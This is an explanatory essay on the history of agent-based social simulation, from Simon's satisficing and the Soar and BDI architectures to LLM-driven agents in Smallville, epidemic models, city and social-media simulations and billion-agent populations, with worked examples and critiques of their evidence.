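Herbert Simon began his career by studying how administrators make decisions. Economic theory assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best one. Simon argued that they lack the time, information and computing power for this, a condition he called bounded rationality. He said that people instead often satisfice, or take the first option that is good enough. Holme and Tsvetkova name his work on bounded rationality as the main reason for his Nobel Prize in economics.

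Suppose Chloe wants a bicycle, and one in five bicycles in a large shop would suit her. If she stops at the first suitable one, she examines an average of 1/0.2 = 5, whether the shop stocks 200 or 2,000. To find the best one, she would have to examine them all. Schelling's households also satisfice, since each moves to the nearest acceptable square even if a better one exists elsewhere.

Satisficing explains how a person picks from a set of options, but many problems take several steps. Simon and Allen Newell wrote programs to solve such problems. One program, the General Problem Solver, compared the present situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If it could not yet carry out that action, making the action possible became its next goal. For example, Chloe is five kilometres from the office and could cover the distance by cycling. Her tyre is flat,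 so pumping it up becomes her next goal. She has no pump, so she first has to borrow one.

### Soar and the warehouse

Newell later wanted one program structure for all of thinking, instead of a new program for each kind of puzzle. Researchers call such a general design a cognitive architecture. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) presented one called Soar, which they wanted to support every kind of mental task and learn from all of them.

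According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), a Soar agent's working memory holds what the agent perceives, its active goals, its intermediate results and any hypothetical situations it is considering. Its long-term memory contains if-then rules. In each cycle, all the rules whose conditions match the working memory take effect at the same time, proposing and ranking possible actions. If the rules do not settle the choice, the agent reaches an impasse. It then makes resolving the impasse a new goal, pursues that goal in the same way, and stores the solution as a new rule.

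Suppose an agent has to fetch a lamp from a warehouse. Two stacks might contain one, and none of the agent's rules favours either. The agent works out that trying the nearer stack first should save walking, and it stores this as a rule. The next time it faces the same choice, it goes to the nearer stack without repeating the reasoning.

Most Soar programs modelled one person at a time. In the early 1990s Kathleen Carley, Newell and colleagues put several Soar agents into a simulated warehouse, where they had to communicate and coordinate to find the items for incoming orders. A record in the grants database Grantome (1991) describes a three-year award of $191,281 to develop the prototype, Plural-Soar. The researchers planned to run it on several computers that could communicate, and to compare the results with studies of people. They wanted to study how training, shared information and task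 difficulty affect a group.

The team also listed what a social agent needs. It has to perceive its surroundings, move about and handle objects, remember places, people and tasks, cope with incomplete instructions, break a task into parts, and communicate. The researchers had managed all of this, but not the last item on the list, "social analysis", which called for models of the other agents and of the organisation.

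An agent without these models can still ask Dan where the lamps are. With a model of Dan, it could predict that he will give the wrong answer because he was away when someone moved them. With a model of the organisation, it could work out that a stock clerk should know, even if it had never met the clerk.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Another widely used design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, grew out of work the philosopher Michael Bratman published in 1987. An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, and they may be wrong. Its desires are situations it would like to bring about, and its intentions are the ones it has committed to pursuing. It also has a library of plans, each listing the conditions it requires and the result it should produce.

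Suppose Ana intends to be at work by nine and has two plans, cycling over the bridge and taking the train. She believes the bridge is open, so she cycles. When she finds it closed, she corrects the belief, keeps the intention and switches to the train. An agent whose only rule was "if it is morning, cycle over the bridge" would be stuck there until a programmer added a rule about closed bridges.

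Writing the plans takes a lot of work. One early BDI program monitored a single control system on the space shuttle Discovery, and its designers supplied 100 plans, more than 25 further plans for choosing among them, and over 1,000 facts. By the 2010s social modellers could choose from more than a dozen designs for how an agent makes decisions, which differed greatly in how much thinking they attributed to a person.

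| Design | How the agent chooses | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | Applies a rule that matches the situation | Simple agents that react quickly |
| BDI | Picks a workable plan for its current intention | Complex tasks in changing surroundings |
| Consumat | Repeats, imitates, compares or deliberates, depending on how satisfied and how certain it is | Consumers and markets |
| ACT-R | Applies one rule at a time, using memories that fade when unused | Psychology experiments |
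| CLARION | Combines explicit rules with trained neural networks | Learning |

Consumat comes closest to Simon's idea, because its agents also limit how much they think. A satisfied consumer who is certain what to expect buys the same brand again, while a satisfied but uncertain one imitates similar people. Only a very dissatisfied consumer works through all the consequences.

The richer designs mostly described one mind in detail and included little about society. The original BDI model did not include communication, learning, emotions or social norms, although later versions added some of these. Researchers used ACT-R mainly to reproduce experiments on individuals.

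### How much detail a model needs

Modellers disagreed about whether social simulations needed such elaborate agents. Adam and Gaudou, in *BDI agents in social simulations*, recount that Axelrod promoted the KISS principle ("Keep It Simple, Stupid") to limit the complexity of agent-based models. The best argument for it is that researchers can find out why a simple model behaves as it does. A model with five yes-or-no assumptions has 32 versions, and a researcher can run them all, but a model with twenty has more than a million. Even Schelling's model, one of the simplest, produced several kinds of behaviour when Boke and colleagues varied its rules.

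In *From KISS to KIDS*, Edmonds and Moss (2005) proposed the opposite approach, "Keep it Descriptive Stupid". The modeller starts with the most direct description of the subject, using all the available evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplifies only when the model and the evidence justify it. Their example is a simulation of household water use in which people influence one another.

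Their best argument is that a modeller who starts with a simple model has to decide what to leave out before knowing whether it matters. Suppose people water their lawns less in a drought partly because their neighbours are watching. A model that includes only the price of water could still match past demand if the effect of price were set high enough, and because it fit well, nobody would see a reason to add the neighbours. A modeller who includes the neighbours from the start can remove them and see what changes.

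In *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, Edmonds (2023) questions the usual hope that every subject has a model simple enough to understand and detailed enough to be useful. Where no such model exists, researchers can study a complex model by building a simpler model of it, much as Baumann and Starnini replaced a language model with a table of its sharing rates.

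Some evidence suggests that the right amount of detail depends on the question. In *Design Versus Cognition*, Carley, Prietula and Lin (1998) compared organisations with several simulation models and with experimental and archival data. Simple agents were better for predicting how a whole organisation performed, but predicting individuals and small groups required agents with more realistic thinking. This favours KISS for asking whether mild preferences can segregate a city, and KIDS for asking what particular residents will do.

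Edmonds and Moss wanted the detail in a descriptive model to come from evidence about its subject. A language model can produce detailed behaviour from a paragraph about a person, which seems to make the descriptive approach easier, but most of that detail comes from training text that the modeller has never seen.

### Memory in a simulated town

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to give LLM agents memory and the ability to plan. In *Generative Agents*, they placed 25 agents in Smallville, a small simulated town in the style of the game The Sims, with houses, a café, a college and a pharmacy. They saw cognitive architectures such as Soar as forerunners whose agents could only follow procedures someone had written. An LLM, in their case GPT-3.5, can respond to almost any situation, but it has no information about an agent's past unless the prompt includes it.

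The full record of an agent's experiences was too long for GPT-3.5's prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts, but Park and colleagues found that irrelevant memories can distract a model. Using a general summary instead led to bland answers. When they asked Isabella, the agent who runs the café, what she was passionate about, she talked about events, projects and cleanliness if she was working from a summary, but mentioned making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party if she was working from selected memories.

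Each agent therefore has a memory stream, a list of everything it has perceived, written in ordinary sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". The program records the times the agent formed and last retrieved each memory. The stream starts with the phrases of a one-paragraph biography that covers the agent's job, family and friends.

When an agent has to act or speak, the program scores every memory on three measures.

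1. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory.
2. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the LLM assigns when the agent forms the memory. Cleaning a room scored 2 and asking someone out on a date scored 8.
3. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the present situation, which the program measures by comparing the vectors of the two texts.

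It then rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Each memory's score is the sum of its three rescaled values. The program puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt until the space runs out.

Suppose Isabella is wondering who could help with the party and has only three memories (the figures are invented).

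| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |
| Maria likes decorating | 20 | 0.905 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.49 + 0.67 + 1 | 2.16 |
| Sam is running for mayor | 40 | 0.818 | 8 | 0.32 | 0 + 1 + 0.20 | 1.20 |

The memory about Maria ranks first. If the prompt has room for two memories, it also includes the one about Sam's candidacy, because that memory's importance makes up for its age.

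As a side effect of the rescaling, a single dramatic event can change which other memories an agent retrieves. Suppose Isabella also remembers a break-up, with an importance of 10 and middling values for recency and relevance. The rescaled importance of Sam's candidacy is then 0.75, so its score falls to 0.95, below that of the empty refrigerator, even though neither memory has changed or has anything to do with the break-up.

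Retrieving a memory also makes it count as recent again, so the agent is more likely to retrieve it again. Memories in ACT-R already worked similarly, becoming easier to retrieve with use and fading without it.

### Reflection and planning

Klaus, a student, often passed his neighbour Wolfgang in the dormitory. When the researchers asked Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, a version of him with only raw observations chose Wolfgang, the person he had met most often. To draw better conclusions, the agents periodically reflect. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the LLM the agent's last 100 memories and asks for the three most pressing questions it could answer from them. The program then retrieves relevant memories and asks the LLM for general insights, along with the memories that support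 each one.

In this way, Klaus concluded that he was dedicated to his research. The program saves such insights in the memory stream, where the agent can retrieve them like any other memory and use them in later reflections. When he could draw on reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who was also absorbed in research.

Agents also need plans, because an action can be plausible at the time but absurd as part of a day. When the researchers asked the LLM what Klaus would do next without giving it a plan, he had lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. Each agent therefore starts the day with an outline of five to eight activities. The LLM divides these into blocks of about an hour, then into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. The program stores the plans in the memory stream too.

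At each step, the program gives the agent a description of what is happening nearby and prompts the LLM to decide whether the agent should react. If John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves John's memories of him, including that Eddy walks when he is thinking about music. If the LLM then decides that John should ask about Eddy's composition, it writes the conversation and revises the rest of John's plan.

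### What each part contributed

To test these parts, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of a two-day run. They asked about the agents' characters, memories, plans, reactions and reflections, with questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" They then repeated the interviews after cutting off access to some or all of the memory stream. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of an agent's life also answered the questions in its voice. For each of five questions, 100 evaluators ranked the five answers by how believable they were.

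The researchers converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system for games. The last column below shows how often the complete agent's answer should beat each of the others, assuming TrueSkill's usual settings.

| Source of the answers | Rating | Complete agent should win |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 29.89 | |
| Without reflections | 26.88 | 69% |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 | 76% |
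| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| Without any of the memory stream | 21.21 | 93% |

Every part helped, though reflection and planning helped less than observations. Park and colleagues put the gap between the complete agent and the one without memories at eight standard deviations. This exaggerates the gap, because their standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more people vote, rather than how much evaluators' judgements varied.

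The gap is also partly a result of the test's design. An agent without memories cannot know who is running for mayor, so it was bound to do badly on some questions. On the other hand, all the versions drew on the complete agent's history. A town whose residents never had plans might have done much worse, as Klaus's three lunches suggest.

The agents beat the crowdworkers, but that does not mean they are more humanlike than people. The crowdworkers were not expert role-players, and the researchers had to replace four of the workers' 25 sets of answers. The evaluators judged only whether answers were believable. Isabella was fictional, so there was no real person to check her answers against, whereas later agents were built from interviews with real people.

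### A party and an election

At the start of the two days, only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a party at the café on Valentine's Day, and only Sam knew he was running for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 knew Sam was running. The researchers checked each claim against the agent's memory stream and found the conversation where it had heard the news. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222 out of a possible 300.

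Isabella invited friends and customers to the party, gathered materials and asked Maria to help decorate. Maria, whose biography mentioned a crush on Klaus, invited him. Of the 12 agents who had heard about the party, five came. Three others said they had conflicting commitments; Rajiv, for example, was preparing an exhibition of his paintings. The remaining four said they were interested but had not put the party in their plans.

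In an ordinary computer game, a programmer would have had to script the invitations, the decorating and the arrivals. The LLM agents started with only Isabella's intention and Maria's crush and produced these events themselves, though the chain could have failed at many points. This is an improvement over Soar, whose procedures were written by hand.

The town provides much weaker evidence about how news spreads among people. The researchers report a single run and have no human town for comparison. The difference between 13 and 8 could easily be chance, or could reflect Isabella's job, since a café owner meets customers all day. A rule-based model in which each meeting passes on news with a fixed probability could match both totals. A researcher could run that model thousands of times, whereas simulating the 25 agents took several days and cost thousands of dollars.

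### Forgetting and politeness

Agents rarely invented whole events. Of 453 answers about whether they knew another resident, 6 were false. More often they failed to retrieve a memory or added unsupported details to one. Rajiv said he had not followed the election closely, although he had heard about Sam. Isabella knew Sam was running but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist.

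An agent named Tom remembered that he should discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but he was not sure there was a party, because he had retrieved one memory without the other. People forget invitations too, but someone who remembers what to do at a party would normally conclude that there is going to be one.

Some behaviour got worse as agents learned more. Once they knew about the bar, several began having lunch there instead of at the café. Others walked into shops after closing time, or into an occupied dormitory bathroom because they assumed it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do.

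The agents were also too agreeable. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their talks by saying how good it had been to speak with him. Other residents suggested that Isabella's party include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she rarely refused, although neither suited her character. Park and colleagues suspect that this agreeableness comes from the training that makes models polite and helpful.

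Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, use Simon's idea to sort errors of this kind. A simulation should keep the limits and biases that people have, such as disliking losses more than they like gains. It should remove those that come from a model's training, such as agreeing in order to be helpful or refusing to act out a conflict. The distinction is useful but can be hard to apply. Rajiv's forgetfulness looks human, but it came from a scoring formula, and only a comparison with people could show whether he forgets the kinds of things they do.

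### Smallville against the warehouse list

The list from the warehouse study offers a way to judge how far the new agents had come in three decades.

| Requirement | How a Smallville resident meets it |
|---|---|
| Perceive the environment | The program reports everything within a set distance |
| Handle objects | The LLM decides how an action changes an object |
| Move about | The LLM picks a place, and ordinary software finds the way |
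| Remember places | A personal map, which can go out of date |
| Remember people | Observations and reflections |
| Remember tasks | Plans saved in the memory stream |
| Cope with incomplete instructions | Isabella got only the idea, place and time of a party |
| Break a task into parts | Days become hours, then minutes |
| Coordinate its own subtasks | A schedule that changes after a reaction |
| Ask and answer questions | Conversation in ordinary language |
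| Give and receive commands | Requests among residents, and commands from users posing as an "inner voice" |
| Talk to one agent or a group | Conversations between two residents |
| Model other agents | Written impressions of them |
| Model the organisation | Only the LLM's general knowledge |

The Soar agents already met all but the last two requirements. Smallville's residents meet several of them far more flexibly, especially handling incomplete instructions and conversation, but they seem to do worse than the Soar agents at group discussion.

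The residents could model each other to some extent. Klaus had an opinion of Maria that went beyond a list of their meetings, and John could guess why Eddy was walking. However, the program does not keep a separate record of what Maria believes. For Klaus to predict that she will look in the wrong place for a book that someone moved while she was out, the LLM has to infer what she believes.

Psychologists test young children with stories of this kind. Taillandier and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved more than 75% of 40 such problems, about as many as a child of six or seven. But models did much worse when researchers changed the familiar stories, and they answered better when asked where someone would "think" an object was than when asked where the person would "look" for it. They also struggled in simulations where each agent had private information, though they did well when every agent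 knew everything. Newer models may do better, but simulating a warehouse whose workers know different things is harder than answering questions about the stories.

Smallville hardly tests the final requirement. The town has an election and several shops, but no firm with managers, budgets or a division of labour. Some residents walked into closed shops because they had missed the opening hours, one of the simplest facts about an organisation. Park and colleagues suggest adding such facts to the descriptions of places. This would probably work, but it would bring back some of the manual writing that the LLM was meant to replace.

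### Larger towns and longer runs

In the software library Concordia, a researcher assembles each agent from components that retrieve memories and prompt the LLM, so Smallville's design is one option among many. In another arrangement, an agent asks what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do. Concordia also has a game master, which decides what happens when an agent attempts something and could stop residents from entering a closed shop. When the game master is itself an LLM, though, it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents.

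Project Sid, from the company Altera, placed 1,000 agents in the building game Minecraft. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (2025) describes how its agents combine language models with a modular control system. The modules run at the same time, so an agent can talk while it works, and a central controller makes the main decisions so that the agent's words match its actions. Agents took up specialised jobs, followed and changed tax rules, and passed on a religion. The engineering is impressive, but the agents may have copied such institutions from the language model's training data.

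Adding agents to a simulation does not make each one more consistent over time. Taillandier and colleagues, whose review covers research up to February 2026, report that a model may answer nearly identical prompts differently even within one session. Yet LLM agents in large groups differ less from one another than people in groups do. An agent can be inconsistent and still closely resemble the others. Suppose ten people say every week whether they like parties, and five always say yes while the other five always say no. If ten LLM agents each say yes nine times out of ten, each will sometimes contradict itself, but all ten have the same personality.

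Memory should help with the contradictions, since an agent that has stored its dislike of parties can retrieve it before answering. It can also preserve mistakes. Larooij and Törnberg warn that agents may recall events they never experienced, and Park and colleagues note that a carefully written conversation could plant a false memory. If 1.3% of new reflections were false, the same rate as in the answers about acquaintances, an agent that saved ten reflections a day would save a false one about every eight days. Later reflections could then build on it, but a two-day run is too short to show much of this.

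The agents that Kong and colleagues ran in conversation for 1,000 rounds kept talking fluently, but the content of what they said barely changed. An agent that mostly retrieves its own past thoughts might get stuck in the same way. Smallville's residents get new material from their jobs, errands and neighbours' news, so they might stay varied for longer. But new material can also make an agent less true to its original character. After two days of other residents' suggestions, Isabella told the researchers that she was very interested in literature, which had not been one of her interests when the simulation began.

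## Whole populations in epidemics, cities and social media

A government that wants to forecast an epidemic or the effect of a tax needs simulated people who match a real population in age, income, household and workplace, and it usually needs far more of them than the 25 invented residents of Smallville. Economists and epidemiologists built such populations for decades before language models, but their simulated people made very few choices of their own.

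### Orcutt's proposal

In *A new type of socio-economic system*, the economist Guy Orcutt (1957) objected that the economic models of his day predicted only totals. In his example, each of 100 people produces one unit of output from either one or two units of input, and nothing without input. If everyone has one unit of input, total output is 100. If half the people have two units and the rest have none, total input is still 100 but output is 50. No equation that predicts total output from total input alone can be right in both cases, although every person follows the same simple rule.

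Orcutt proposed simulating individual people, households and firms. A table would give each unit's probability of actions such as marrying or having a child in the next month, given its circumstances, and the computer would draw a random number to decide whether the action happened. For an action with a probability of 0.139, the computer would draw a number from 1 to 1,000, and the action would happen if the number was 139 or lower. The result would change the unit's circumstances, and could change other units' too, before the next month began. Microsimulation grew out of this proposal, although it mostly left out the interaction between units.

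Orcutt thought the computers of 1957 could handle tens of thousands of units, and expected substantially more within ten years. He doubted that millions would add much, unless someone wanted predictions about very small parts of society. Random draws give a simulated share p a standard error of

√(p · (1 − p) / N),

where N is the number of units. For a share of 50%, that is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 units and 0.05 with a million. Few questions about a whole country need the second figure. The real shortage was of knowledge about how people behave, which the US National Academies later gave as one reason why most of Orcutt's hopes had not come true.

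### Fitting people to a census

Census offices publish totals for each district but usually keep individual records private, while surveys supply full records for only a few people. Modellers combine the two to make a synthetic population, a set of artificial people whose characteristics add up to the published totals. The standard method is iterative proportional fitting, which W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan described in 1940.

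Suppose a district has 1,000 adults. The census shows that 600 are under 65 and 400 are older, and that 500 work and 500 do not, but not how many of the older people work. A regional survey of 100 adults recorded both facts about each person. The method multiplies the survey counts for each age group by

census total / current total,

so that the ages match. It then does the same for work, which slightly disturbs the ages, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

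| | Survey | After matching age | After matching work | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, works | 50 | 428.6 | 432.7 | 432 |
| Under 65, does not work | 20 | 171.4 | 169.8 | 168 |
| 65 or over, works | 5 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 68 |
| 65 or over, does not work | 25 | 333.3 | 330.2 | 332 |

The census totals alone would also fit a district where 200 older people work. The method excludes this possibility because it preserves the survey's link between age and work. If that link is different in this district, the fitted table will be wrong, and comparing it with the totals will not expose the error.

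The modeller then copies survey records until each group is large enough. The 432 younger workers come from 50 real respondents, so each respondent appears about nine times. A synthetic population is therefore based on information about fewer people than it contains, even before the modeller adds behaviour.

### Detailed contacts and fixed compliance

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory used synthetic populations to simulate traffic, then disease. Their program EpiSims, which Stephen Eubank and colleagues described in Nature in 2004, followed about 1.6 million synthetic residents of Portland, Oregon, as they moved between home, work, school and other places. People could infect each other only when they were in the same place at the same time. In simulated smallpox outbreaks, the most important factor was how early infected people withdrew to their homes. The researchers set this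 timing rather than having the program simulate it.

Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London developed the epidemic ABM with the greatest political influence, originally for influenza, and adapted it to COVID-19. It placed synthetic people in households, schools and workplaces. The group published Report 9 on 16 March 2020, a week before Britain locked down. The report projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals responded to the virus.

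The people in this model had detailed contacts but made hardly any decisions. For a policy of quarantining the whole household of anyone with symptoms, the group assumed that 50% of households would comply and cut their contacts in the community by 75%. The average cut across households under the policy is therefore 0.5 · 0.75, or 37.5%, whether ten people or a thousand die that day.

The assumption about behaviour mattered most for the headline figure. In the simplest epidemic model, if each infected person initially infects R others, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies

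z = 1 − e^(−R · z).

With R at 2.4, the value Ferguson's group mainly used, z is 88%, compared with 81% in their more detailed model. If frightened people halve their contacts for the whole epidemic, R falls to 1.2 and z to 31%. Ferguson's group called it unlikely that people would show no such reaction, and American phone data support that view. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points.

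The figure of 510,000 deaths was therefore a baseline for comparing policies, and no later death count can confirm or refute it. Many newspapers nevertheless treated it as a forecast.

Reviewers examined the code as well as the assumptions. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge reran it in 2020 and got results close to the published ones, which showed that the published results were reproducible but not that they were right. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues reported in Nature Computational Science that the results were most sensitive to 19 of the model's 940 settings, and that the model magnified uncertainty about its inputs by up to 300%. One of the most influential settings was how far social distancing reduces contacts in the community. Better measurements of the virus would have removed only part of the uncertainty, because some of it was about what people would do. Edeling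 and colleagues also found that the model fitted the observed data poorly.

### Agents that decide whether to stay at home

In 2023 Ross Williams and colleagues built an epidemic model that uses ChatGPT, instead of fixed compliance, to decide whether each agent stays at home. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) describe the model and test the wording of its prompts in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*. The model has 100 agents in a fictional town, two of them infected at the start. Each day, every agent's prompt gives its name, age, personality and job, any symptoms it has, and the share of the town that caught the virus the day before. The prompt then asks whether the agent should stay at home for the entire day. An agent that goes out meets five others, and each meeting between an infected and a susceptible agent has a 10% chance of passing on the virus.

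*Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes an epidemic simulation in which agents with a fever or cough often stayed at home. When the prompt also reported new cases in the town, agents without symptoms began to stay at home too, which made the outbreak much smaller. Some runs produced several waves because agents went out again once cases had fallen, a mechanism that a fixed compliance rate rules out.

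Williams and Hosseinichimeh fitted a curve to the agents' decisions. In runs that differed only in the agents' names, the share going out was approximately

0.88 − 21.3 · c + 138.9 · c²,

where c is the share of the town newly infected the day before. With no new cases, 88% go out. At 1% the figure is 68%, and at 4.4%, the example in the published prompt, it is 21%.

Contacts, however, are much cruder than in the Imperial model, because agents meet at random and have no households or workplaces. *Crowd* (2024) presents a version in which agents meet their neighbours on a network, but every agent has the same number of them. The waves are also weak evidence that the agents resemble people, since any rule that keeps more people at home when cases rise could produce them.

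The curve also depends on the prompt. Replacing "knows about" with "is aware of" made no measurable difference, but changing it to "learned about" lowered the share of agents going out by about ten percentage points. Agents with enough savings went out more, although Williams and Hosseinichimeh had expected them to stay at home more. The researchers suggest that the model associated working without needing the money with enjoying the job.

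### The cost of asking everyone

In June 2023, one run with 100 agents and 50 steps cost about $2 and could take more than two hours. That is 5,000 decisions at $0.0004 and about 1.4 seconds each. New York City has about 8.4 million people, so the same run for the whole city would need

8,400,000 · 50 = 420,000,000 decisions.

At the 2023 price, one run would cost $168,000, and it would take 19 years if the program asked one agent at a time. Sending many questions at once would solve the time problem without lowering the cost. One run is also not enough, and a hundred would cost $16.8 million. Even at a hundredth of the 2023 price, a hundred runs would cost $168,000, and testing ten wordings of the prompt would raise that to $1.68 million.

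### One answer for each type of person

If the prompt describes only a person's age, sex, district and income, everyone with the same description receives the same prompt. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, therefore ask the language model a yes-or-no question a few times for each type of person, or archetype. The share of yes answers becomes that type's probability of acting, and the program draws each person's decision from it. If two of three answers are yes, each person of that type acts with probability 2/3, so people of the same type can still behave differently.

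Researchers built a synthetic New York of 8.4 million people from census data, with households, workplaces and other contacts, and used GPT-3.5 to decide whether people would isolate and whether they would work. In the first test, 400 queries were enough to simulate everyone's willingness to work. The simulated changes in employment correlated positively with official figures in three of the five boroughs, and the correlation rose when the prompt included case numbers and government payments.

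Chopra and colleagues then fitted three kinds of agents to data from before 2021 and compared their forecasts of unemployment and infections from 2021 onwards. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| How agents decide | Agents simulated | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per type | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Written equations only | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
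| One query per agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Asking each agent separately did worst, but this is weak evidence against using individual answers. To keep the number of queries equal, the researchers limited this version to 300 agents, so each infected agent represented 28,000 New Yorkers. The written equations were also a weak baseline, because they had no rule for isolating when cases rose. The result supports modelling the whole city and letting behaviour respond to the epidemic, but it does not show that a language model supplies that response better than a good written rule would. GPT-3.5's training data may also have included information about the pandemic it was helping to forecast, a risk that Chopra and colleagues acknowledge.

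The method loses much of the variation between individuals. The 400 queries consist of about 133 different prompts, each run three times, or one prompt for every 63,000 people. With three answers, a type's probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the model's chance of answering yes is 10%, all three answers will be no 73% of the time (0.9³), and then nobody of that type acts. Using six answers instead of three improved GPT-3.5's results.

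A simulated person whose behaviour is drawn afresh each week also has no lasting habits. Suppose half the people of a type always stay at home and the other half never do. The method gives everyone of that type a 1/2 probability of staying at home each week. After ten weeks, 99.9% of the simulated people have gone out at least once, compared with half of the real people. The simulation has the right number at home every week, but the virus can reach almost twice as many people as it could in reality.

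The number of queries can fall even further. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduces the main results of Williams's town from 462 decisions by a DeepSeek model. A single curve was fitted to those decisions and added to an ordinary epidemic model. This cut the peak to a seventh of its height in the model without behaviour and roughly doubled the epidemic's length. The model with the curve also produced one wave or several, depending on how infectious the virus was. These results evidently did not require the agents' names and personalities.

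### City journeys and online crowds

Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenCity* that agents with their own memories cannot simply share an answer. Two accountants of the same age, for example, may have had different mornings. Their system simulates the daily movements of up to 10,000 agents in six cities. It groups agents with similar fixed characteristics and describes each group once in a joint prompt, then adds each agent's own memories and surroundings.

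The simulation ran about 635 times faster than before, taking about an hour for 10,000 agents. Much of the speedup came from sending other requests while waiting for replies. The number of requests fell by 74%, but the amount of text fell by only 46%, so at a fixed price for text the cost would fall by roughly half.

Yan and colleagues first measured how well grouping agents preserved their behaviour. With GPT-4o, the most likely choice matched up to 96% of the time, which shows that grouping changes their behaviour little, but not that the agents behave like residents. To test whether they do, the researchers compared the distances agents travelled, the flows between districts and the mixing of income groups with real data from the six cities. The LLM agents did about as well as an established rule-based model of movement, or better, although the rule-based model is far cheaper to run.

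OASIS, which Ziyi Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates up to a million users of platforms like X and Reddit. Agents see posts chosen by a recommendation system and can reply, share, follow or vote. The researchers compared the spread of simulated posts with that of real ones. They also repeated an experiment on herding in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave comments on a news site a random first vote. In the original experiment, an initial upvote raised the final score by 25% on average, while other users corrected an initial downvote. The simulated agents were more likely than the human users to follow a downvote with more downvotes.

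A researcher who used such agents to study online pile-ups would therefore overestimate them. Simulating a million agents with this tendency would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. The tendency may be related to the false consensus in small discussion groups.

### A billion agents and 8.3 billion personas

Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, trained a much smaller program to imitate the language model's answers, which avoided most of the queries to the language model itself. Their billion agents discussed statements such as "The Earth is flat" on an artificial network. Each agent had one of 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, so about 100,000 agents shared each profile.

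To check the small program, they varied the share of the language model's answers that it replaced, from none to all, in a network of 10,000 agents. Opinions followed similar paths. They also ran the full simulation five times, and the standard deviation of the number who agreed was at most 0.0038% of its mean. A billion independent coin tosses with a 40% chance of heads would give 0.0039%, so this stability follows from the number of agents, whatever they are like. In a separate game about trusting strangers with money, Guan and colleagues found that the average amount agents sent depended on which language model they used. Adding agents cannot remove that difference.

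*S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models Chinese households making financial decisions. The researchers constructed 500 million personas and simulated 12 million of them. Each household decided whether to make a large purchase on credit, once with a limit of 20,000 yuan and once with a limit of 30,000. One language model with 421 million parameters, trained on survey answers, generated all 24 million decisions in about four hours on 14 graphics processors. A separate program kept each household's accounts for the following year.

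The model predicted 74.6% of held-out survey answers correctly, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer to each question. In a smaller test, giving the model the respondent's profile raised its accuracy from 71.2% to 74.4%. The personas therefore contain only a little information about individuals.

In the simulation of 12 million households, for example, all 2,364,307 households whose decision maker was 65 or older put off the purchase under both limits. Real pensioners surely differ more than that, and Li and colleagues advise testing this behaviour against real demand first. The results also depended on the language of the prompts. In a smaller set of scenarios, raising the limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan with English prompts and by 1,194 yuan with Chinese ones.

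The researchers also compared forecasts with the recorded spending of 1,060 real households around China's 2018 tax cut. A larger model, with 9 billion parameters, had an average error 2% smaller than the error from assuming that each household's spending would not change, but its forecast of average spending was 20% too low. The small model used for the 12 million households had an error 38% larger than the no-change assumption did. It also had households respond to a tax cut worth about 221 yuan by spending about 2,000 yuan less over four months. Until the small model's forecasts improve, the large simulation shows more about the software's speed than about Chinese households.

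*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has the most personas, 8.3 billion, or roughly one for every person alive. Each has up to 1,290 characteristics, and the researchers have released about a million of them. The personas are meant for testing products on simulated customers, who answer surveys, talk to chatbots and use websites and apps. The researchers ran 18,189 trials, about two for every million personas. Most tasks used about 1,000 personas with each of three language models. The agents did not interact with each other, so MatrAIx does not simulate a society.

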